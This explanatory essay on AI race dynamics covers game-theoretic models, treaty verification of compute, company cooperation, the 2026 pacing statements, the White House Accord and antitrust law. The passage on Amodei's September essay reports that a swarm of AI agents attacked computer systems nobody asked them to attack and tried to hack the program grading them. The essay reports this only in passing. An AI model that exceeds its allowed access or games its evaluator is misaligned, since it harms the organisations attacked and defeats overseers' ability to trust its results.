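We can use Axelrod's scoring to work out when restraint is the better strategy. A player who cheats on a cooperator gets T = 5 points. Two cooperators get R = 3 each, and two cheaters get P = 1 each. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Let q be the chance per round that the other side detects cheating, and suppose that cooperation ends for good once it does.

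A player who cheats once gains T − R immediately. If the other side notices, the cheat then loses R − P in every later round. Losing one point in every later round is like losing d + d² + d³ + …, or d ÷ (1 − d), points today. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if q × (R − P) × d ÷ (1 − d) is at least T − R. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R)

The same condition covers a player who plans to cheat in every round until the other side notices.

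With Axelrod's scores, a side that cheats gains 2 points now and risks losing 2 points in each later round. If cheating is always detected, restraint holds when d is at least 0.5. If the other side catches only one in four cases of cheating, d must be at least 0.8. The last column of the table shows the results when cheating is more tempting.

| Chance of catching a cheat each round | d needed if T = 5 | d needed if T = 13 |
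|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

So better inspection can make up for some impatience. But meeting the condition only makes lasting restraint possible, because two players who each expect the other to cheat will go on cheating, no matter how patient they are.

The threat to go back to cutting corners must also leave the other side worse off if carried out. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed, players earn less in each round when they all show restraint (R) than when they all cut corners (P). Only the risk of losing everything at the end gives them a reason to want joint restraint, so without that risk the threat would not deter them.

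### A prize that ends the game

All of this depends on there being later rounds. Suppose d is 0.9 and detection is certain. Restraint in every round is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 points. A rival that cheats gets 5 points now and 1 in each later round, worth 14 in all, so it does better by showing restraint.

The game could also include a 100-point prize that ends the game once won. If a cheat has a one in five chance of winning it before the other side can respond, the cheat expects 5 points now, 20 from the prize, and 7.2 from the rounds that follow if it doesn't win. The total is 32.2, so cheating is better than cooperating even though the other side is certain to notice. The loser can't punish the winner by withholding cooperation, because the winner no longer needs it.

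A rival that cheats with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects only 23.1 points, so restraint is the better choice. Inspectors therefore have to catch a violation while the violator is still far from winning.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race in which the final prize is worth far more than anything the players earn along the way. Adding players who use tit for tat did not make the race safer. Slowing violators down during the race could make it safer, even though the punisher lost speed too. When the sanction was strong enough to stop both the violator and the punisher, careful play spread throughout the conditions in which players would otherwise cut corners against their common interest.

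Cutting off a violator's supply of chips would be a sanction of this kind. Han and colleagues also found that punishment can hold back useful innovation. Rewarding careful players, for example by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoided that problem in several of their scenarios.

### What an agreement needs

The parties must first recognise a shared danger, because R is greater than P only if both would rather stop than race. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that even bitter enemies usually have some interest in common, such as avoiding a war that neither wants. Each government must believe in the danger and believe that the other does too.

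Rivals also need a limit that both can recognize. Schelling thought they tend to settle on limits that stand out. Armies in the Second World War could keep to a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have led to arguments about how much and where. A ban on AI training runs above a fixed size is closer to that kind of rule than a promise to develop AI responsibly is.

Verification raises q, and fast verification also lowers the chance that a cheater wins before anyone responds. Robert Keohane, another political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments create international institutions largely to learn what others are doing and to make further agreements easier to reach. An institution can also make states more patient, because a state that breaks one agreement may lose the benefits of several others.

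Responses to a violation should start small. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied communities that shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations. The arrangements that lasted usually had mild penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeat offenders. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules on common land might demand some saké, but the village could banish a persistent offender.

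Ending cooperation permanently deters cheating more strongly than suspending it, but a single false alarm would end the agreement. A temporary suspension may be enough. With Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma scores, and each round valued at 0.9 times the one before (d = 0.9), a two-round suspension removes the gain from cheating if detection is certain. If the other side detects only one cheat in four, the suspension must last six rounds. Suspension works only if nobody can win the AI race while it lasts.

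Each party also needs a share of the gains, or it has no reason to join. The parties need a way to talk in a crisis, since an accident can look like an attack or a breach. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a similar plan for AI incidents.

Finally, an agreement should include rules for leaving. A government signs more readily if it knows it can leave, and a notice period gives the others time to prepare. For AI, the notice period should be longer than a departing country would need to build a system that gives it a decisive advantage.

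### How earlier agreements fared

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs before negotiating the controls.

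Both governments saw the danger, and the Baruch Plan would have given inspectors great powers, but each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project while the United States kept its monopoly. The Soviet Union refused, and tested a bomb in 1949. A plan that required China to stop developing AI while the United States kept its sevenfold advantage in compute would have the same flaw.

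Nuclear inspection did better on a narrower task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited. A new protocol in 1997 gave them wider access. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the declarations within months of starting work, but other governments failed to stop the country's weapons programme. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. These cases show that inspectors can miss undeclared sites and that detection achieves little without an effective response.

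The United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons that each could check from outside the other's territory. In their 1972 agreements, they limited missiles and missile defences and promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defence agreement did not allow one. Washington protested for years but did not abandon the agreement. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

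The two countries also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme.

By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other enough to allow on-site inspections. That year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two missiles looked identical from the outside. They carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. The treaty removed nearly 2,700 missiles before it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew with six months' notice after accusing Russia of cheating.

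The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Members could not trade in these gases with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose markets and supplies. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still held back until richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay the extra costs of switching. Every country eventually joined.

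Monitoring worked too. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Montreal Protocol had an easier task than an AI agreement would have. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting gases, and no country expected to gain global dominance from producing them. An AI agreement would require states to give up something they think might give them a decisive advantage.

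AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model and run a hospital's software. Inspectors can't be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model, as they can when they watch a missile being crushed. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. But advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which makes inspection easier.

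### A treaty that pauses development if tests go badly

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty covering civilian and military models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Government AI safety institutes would test each model during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused.

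Accredited private auditors would check developers' security and management. Cloud companies would identify their large customers and report how much compute those customers used. Governments would track chip sales, search remotely for undeclared data centres and allow inspections. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory, and it would need both the United States and China.

Making a stop conditional on test results could make the treaty easier to sign. Governments that disagree about the danger can't easily agree to stop now, but they might agree to stop if a test goes badly. An optimistic government would expect its models to pass, so it would expect to give up little by signing.

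This makes the tests very important, and they are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Rewording a question slightly can change the results. Tests can also miss a dangerous ability, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The parties would need to agree beforehand on which results require a pause, because neither will want to interpret an ambiguous result in a way that hurts its own companies.

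The United States and China would also have to trust each other's testers. Because of secrecy, each country's institute may be able to examine closely only the models built in that country. China would then rely on an American institute to stop an American company, and vice versa. The proposal leaves each state to enforce its own pauses and has no scale of penalties for a state that refuses.

Scholefield and colleagues think trade and benefit sharing are the most promising ways to attract members. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. They also review a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries that meet safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as members of the Montreal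 Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying gases with non-members.

### Agreements that bind only once others join

A government may accept a limit but fear being the only one to keep it. It can sign an agreement that takes effect only after enough others have joined. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the gases it restricted.

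In a coordination game, this removes the main obstacle, because nobody has to go first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need inspection and penalties, because each side still gains by cheating after the agreement takes effect.

It is hard to choose the trigger that brings an agreement into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Several have not, so it is still not in force 30 years later. A trigger based on compute could be too easy to meet. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so an agreement that required ratification by countries with 80 or even 85 per cent of it could take effect without China. It would be safer to require both the United States and China to ratify. Each would then have a veto, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little if either stayed out.

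### Checking limits on compute

Existing laws mostly rely on developers to report how much compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four checks:

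- Declared models and their outputs really came from the declared work.
- These models, and their data and code, follow the rules.
- Known data centres did nothing else.
- No large data centre is hidden.

A rival that cheats will exploit the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent sources of evidence, each of which could eventually cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like electric current. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

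Several weak methods can be strong in combination. If each of the six had a one-in-five chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, together they would catch it 74 per cent of the time. With Axelrod's scores, that detection rate would lower the d needed for restraint from 0.83 to 0.58.

Hidden data centres are the hardest part of enforcing an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. Four set a strict cap on the number of calculations that may go into training one model, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table combines the paper's account of what a hidden site would look like with a rough calculation of how long it would take to reach each cap, assuming that each chip (an Nvidia H100 or its equivalent) does 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

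| Chips | What an observer would see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant that satellites can usually spot | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

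Inspectors could probably enforce the highest cap. A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would take decades to exceed it, and one that could exceed it within a year would be hard to hide. The lowest cap would be harder to enforce, since 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it in a month. As algorithms improve, governments will have to lower the caps to prevent the same dangers, which will make enforcement harder.

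The 10,000-chip figure for satellites comes from a single study using public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, while a state that disguises a site may hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop this number from growing.

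At known sites, inspectors can compare what the chips do with what the operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 episodes he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

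An operator could still corrupt the recording of permitted work that the detector relies on. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recording that set the alarm level could completely hide one kind of disguised training. The detector raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would not have known anything was wrong. He used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

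The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, but the false alarms are another reason not to treat a single alarm as a breach.

### Inspection and secrets

A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and an inspector who can see them might copy them. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. It therefore considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now.

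*Local detours on a narrow path* points out that China lets IAEA staff inspect its civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese regulators. But an AI model's weights reveal more about how to build a competing product than uranium records do.

Engineers are trying to let inspectors check a data centre's work without seeing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a data centre that records everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work in a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak. The operator would then have to show that the recorded work left too few chip-hours for a violation.

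In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. For each message, the device calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the message changes but doesn't reveal the message's contents. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the messages. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching messages in a secure facility, where computers check them without showing them to anyone. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing it.

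The operator can watch the line to the inspectors and confirm that only hashes leave the building. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. However, Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, with no results from a working data centre. The device would not prevent secret training, though it would make it hard to get the trained model out of the building. It also does nothing about undeclared data centres.

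Another approach uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep data hidden even from the owner of the computer. A company could run an agreed test on its secret model there and give the inspector only the result, with proof that the test ran correctly. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the proof depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip, and is worthless if those numbers leak. A Chinese laboratory using American chips would have to trust the American manufacturer.

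Nvidia already sells AI chips with this kind of protection. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four large AI vendors it examined offered it to customers who use their models over the internet.

Much of the remaining equipment will take years. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for treaties, such as chips that measure their own use, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that such chips will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough are in use. By then, chip production may be less concentrated and harder to track. He suggests that inspectors, like the IAEA, aim for equipment that reveals tampering, because no equipment can resist a determined state for ever.

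Chinese and Western scholars are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend joint research on methods that both countries can trust, and discuss how to turn broad safety goals into checkable claims.

Chatham House expects serious cooperation on AI only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than acting. Governments would then have no time to develop inspection from scratch. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) therefore recommends building an incomplete system in advance, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly once they want to. They could begin with records of chip sales, satellite images and protection for whistleblowers, none of which requires a new kind of chip or access to anyone's model weights.

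## Cooperation between AI companies

Companies can start to cooperate without waiting for a treaty between governments, and several tried in 2026. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is the source of much of the theory. It was the first full account of why AI companies may spend too little on safety and what would help them cooperate to improve it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time.

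### Why companies may spend too little on safety

A carmaker fits good brakes because customers want them, victims can sue and regulators can order a recall. AI companies have the same reasons to be careful, but Askell and her colleagues think the reasons are weaker. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. An accident may also hurt people who never bought the product, and the company may never have to pay for that harm. Caution also takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to release a product gets the scarce chips and staff and keeps its customers. They acknowledge that being first may bring little advantage, because later companies can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. In that case, the pressure to cut corners would be much weaker.

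They believe many companies would rather be careful if the others were too, and name five factors that make such cooperation more likely. We can measure the effects of four of them in the simple race described earlier, where a company that cuts corners throughout has a 60 per cent risk of losing everything. In that race, a company needed to be 68 per cent confident that its rival would be careful before being careful itself was the better choice. The table shows how that figure changes when one payoff changes by 10 points.

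| Factor | Change in the race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% |
| Shared upside | Two careful companies each get 10 more | 52% |
| Low advantage | A company that exploits a careful rival gets 10 less | 52% |
| Low exposure | A careful company with a careless rival gets 10 more | 53% |
| Shared downside | Two careless companies each get 10 less | 53% |

The fifth factor, high trust, is confidence that other companies will cooperate. To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that follow safety standards.

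Competition does not always reduce spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes at its rivals' expense, the agencies together spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

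Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves avoidable accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, the agencies aim for 53 per cent more training than would maximise the industry's profit, but 3 per cent less than would be best for the industry and its customers together.

The model's supplier may have the opposite problem, because its safety training helps every agency but its fees recover only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat subscription and can bargain for half of the benefit, and if its training carries over only partly to the agencies' work (again 0.5), it does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. A legal minimum would raise safety spending, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of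 the market.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies pay for their chatbots' mistakes, so his result is compatible with the 2019 argument. Competition encourages safety when customers notice the harm and blame the seller, but it does much less to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position, and they also compete to be first, which his main model does not include.

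### From the July statement to the September lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison reported 1,324 by early August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind.

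They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that AI may soon do most AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

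thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI's response that at some point the world may need to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could afford to slow down alone. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a coordination game, which trust can solve. The signers want a way to slow down together, which suggests that they, at least, would use it. But they signed as individuals, and their companies' investors may feel differently.

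In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. One reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

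He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believed that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
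2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked the American government for a narrow waiver. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver before working on safety.

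The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. A company can let in evaluators, publish its safety research or warn others about an incident without restricting what anyone sells, so these steps need not wait. A joint limit on the speed of progress is different because it restricts competition directly.

Critics suspected Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader has the most to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Amodei had given critics some grounds for suspicion by writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work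 "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But that promise may be necessary to get any company to agree, and a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to let outsiders monitor its unreleased models.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply.

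### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

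1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

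The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings. Some months after those warnings, OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A committee that hears directly from the safety team might have acted on the warnings.

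The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. But the Accord has no legal force or penalties, and no Chinese developer signed it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish the results of their audits. It contains nothing about sharing the benefits of AI, so a company could comply and keep all its profits.

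Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. By then, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

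Amodei also described how competition could spread good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety policies, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the policy. This seems plausible for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up a year's lead, and Amodei now wants laws as well.

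### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the pressure to race into parts. In its model, three companies split their compute among customers, safety research and research into stronger models. They start with AI that can automate AI engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, each puts half its compute into research, and they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

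Delay reduces the danger because it gives safety research more time. Gan asks how large the reduction must be before a company will accept one more month of delay. The answer, which he calls the hurdle, is

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, here 3. The discount rate r, 0.25 per cent a month, measures their impatience for profits. κ, here 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves a company's chance of winning the market. π, here one half, is the prize for winning as a share of what the whole industry will be worth. The hurdle has three parts.

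| Source of the pressure | Formula | Size, per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting profits sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the danger to the other companies | (N − 1) × r | 0.50 |
| Trying to win the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

If the companies chose one speed together, only the first part would remain. They would count the danger to all three, and one of them would win the prize at any speed. A racing company will therefore wait another month only if the wait reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the companies would require if they chose together.

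The next table shows what would happen if one or both of the other pressures disappeared. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| | Compute spent on research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They count the danger to everyone but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They ignore the danger to others but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
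| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule would reduce the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize first would achieve 63 of those points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. But if the companies already considered the danger to everyone, removing the prize would contribute only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. Gan's average over both orders is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead of 75.

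For these figures, Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. He didn't measure how strongly real companies want to win. If they would race for some other reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, he would be wrong to attribute their racing to the prize. His common rule would also nearly halt research, which no company has proposed. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

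Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could make companies spend more on safety, but the companies would respond by racing faster. If all three raised the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

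A fall of 21 points would still be a large benefit. In Gan's model, one company slowing almost to a halt on its own would achieve less, reducing the risk to 57 per cent. The Accord's weakness is that it doesn't require companies to spend five times as much on safety, or any particular amount.

Gan identifies one alternative to a common rule. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This would also spread the knowledge needed to build AI, which is one form of benefit sharing. But a company could still gain a temporary lead by publishing its findings a few months late, and foreign rivals could use whatever the companies published. Releasing a finished model's weights is not enough, because the developer may already be training the next model with methods it keeps secret.

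### When a slowdown is a cartel

In Gan's model, more competitors make the race more dangerous. Two companies put 11 per cent of their compute into research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent chance. Competition law, however, normally favours more competitors. An agreement between the companies could reduce the danger without reducing their number, but it might also be a cartel.

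The main American law against cartels is the Sherman Act of 1890. Under it, courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by a rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan points out that the Justice Department applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. That should help the Accord's regular meetings on safety standards, although such meetings between competitors may still attract suspicion.

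An agreement between competitors can break antitrust law even if its purpose is to protect the public. An American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI companies that agree to slow down, even if it believed the danger was real.

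Past cases against carmakers show why regulators are suspicious of cooperation between rivals. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. These companies had cooperated on technology, as AI companies propose to do, but they held back protection for the public.

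Both kinds of agreement may make new models arrive later, so a delay alone can't tell them apart. The following signs can help.

| What to check | Suggests protection | Suggests a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies limit | Research or training above a stated level of danger | Prices, sales, or the release of models that pass safety tests |
| What happens to the spare chips | They serve more customers, and prices fall | They stand idle, or prices rise |
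| When the limit ends | When models pass tests agreed in advance | When the companies choose |
| Who sets and checks it | Public officials and outside evaluators | The companies, in private |
| How it treats newcomers | They face the same safety rules | They face stricter rules than the members |

The second sign is the hardest to fake. In Gan's model, racing companies use 45 per cent of their compute to serve customers. Under the best common rule that delays progress by no more than a year, research takes 7.7 per cent and customers get 87.3 per cent, nearly twice as much. Customers would wait longer for better models, but existing ones should become cheaper. To keep prices high, companies would have to withhold the extra chips or buy fewer, and regulators could check for both. The model doesn't include prices, so it doesn't prove that customers would be better off overall. The companies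 could strengthen their case by using some of the spare compute to provide cheap access in poor countries.

An agreement could pass all these tests and still protect the leader. If every company cuts its research by the same proportion, their ranking hardly changes. A ceiling on capability would limit the leader first and let the others catch up, so Anthropic's willingness to accept one would be a good answer to Karpf.

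The subscribers who sued in September must show that the companies actually agreed, because American law does not forbid competitors to do the same thing independently. Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of an agreement, and a joint request for new laws is generally legal even if those laws would reduce competition. The companies also did not appear to be slowing down much. Eleven days after the suit, OpenAI announced a new personal assistant and other products designed to make its AI more capable and independent.

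Regulators could publish guidance on what AI companies may do together, without exempting them from the law. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, because the law already allows some of this sharing. It could not protect an agreement to limit the speed of AI development from private lawsuits, because courts don't have to follow a regulator's opinion.

An antitrust waiver would need supervision. During the pandemic in 2020, the American government used the Defense Production Act to let suppliers of medical goods coordinate under official sponsorship. Before such an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that its purpose could not be achieved in a way that restricts competition less. A waiver for AI could follow the same model, with published records, an expiry date and a ban on discussing prices.

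Congress could instead set the speed limit itself, as Amodei proposed in November. Companies would then be obeying a law, so they wouldn't need permission to make an agreement with one another. Unlike a waiver, a law would also bind developers that refused to join such an agreement.

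## Cooperation between states

An American law could limit how fast Anthropic and Google develop AI, but it could not do the same for DeepSeek or Moonshot. To limit developers in both countries, the United States and China would need to reach some understanding. In 2026 governments tried three kinds of arrangement. The United States and China made a deal with each other, larger groups of countries set up bodies with a worldwide purpose, and the United States formed a group with its partners to protect supplies of AI technology.

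| | Members | What it does | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
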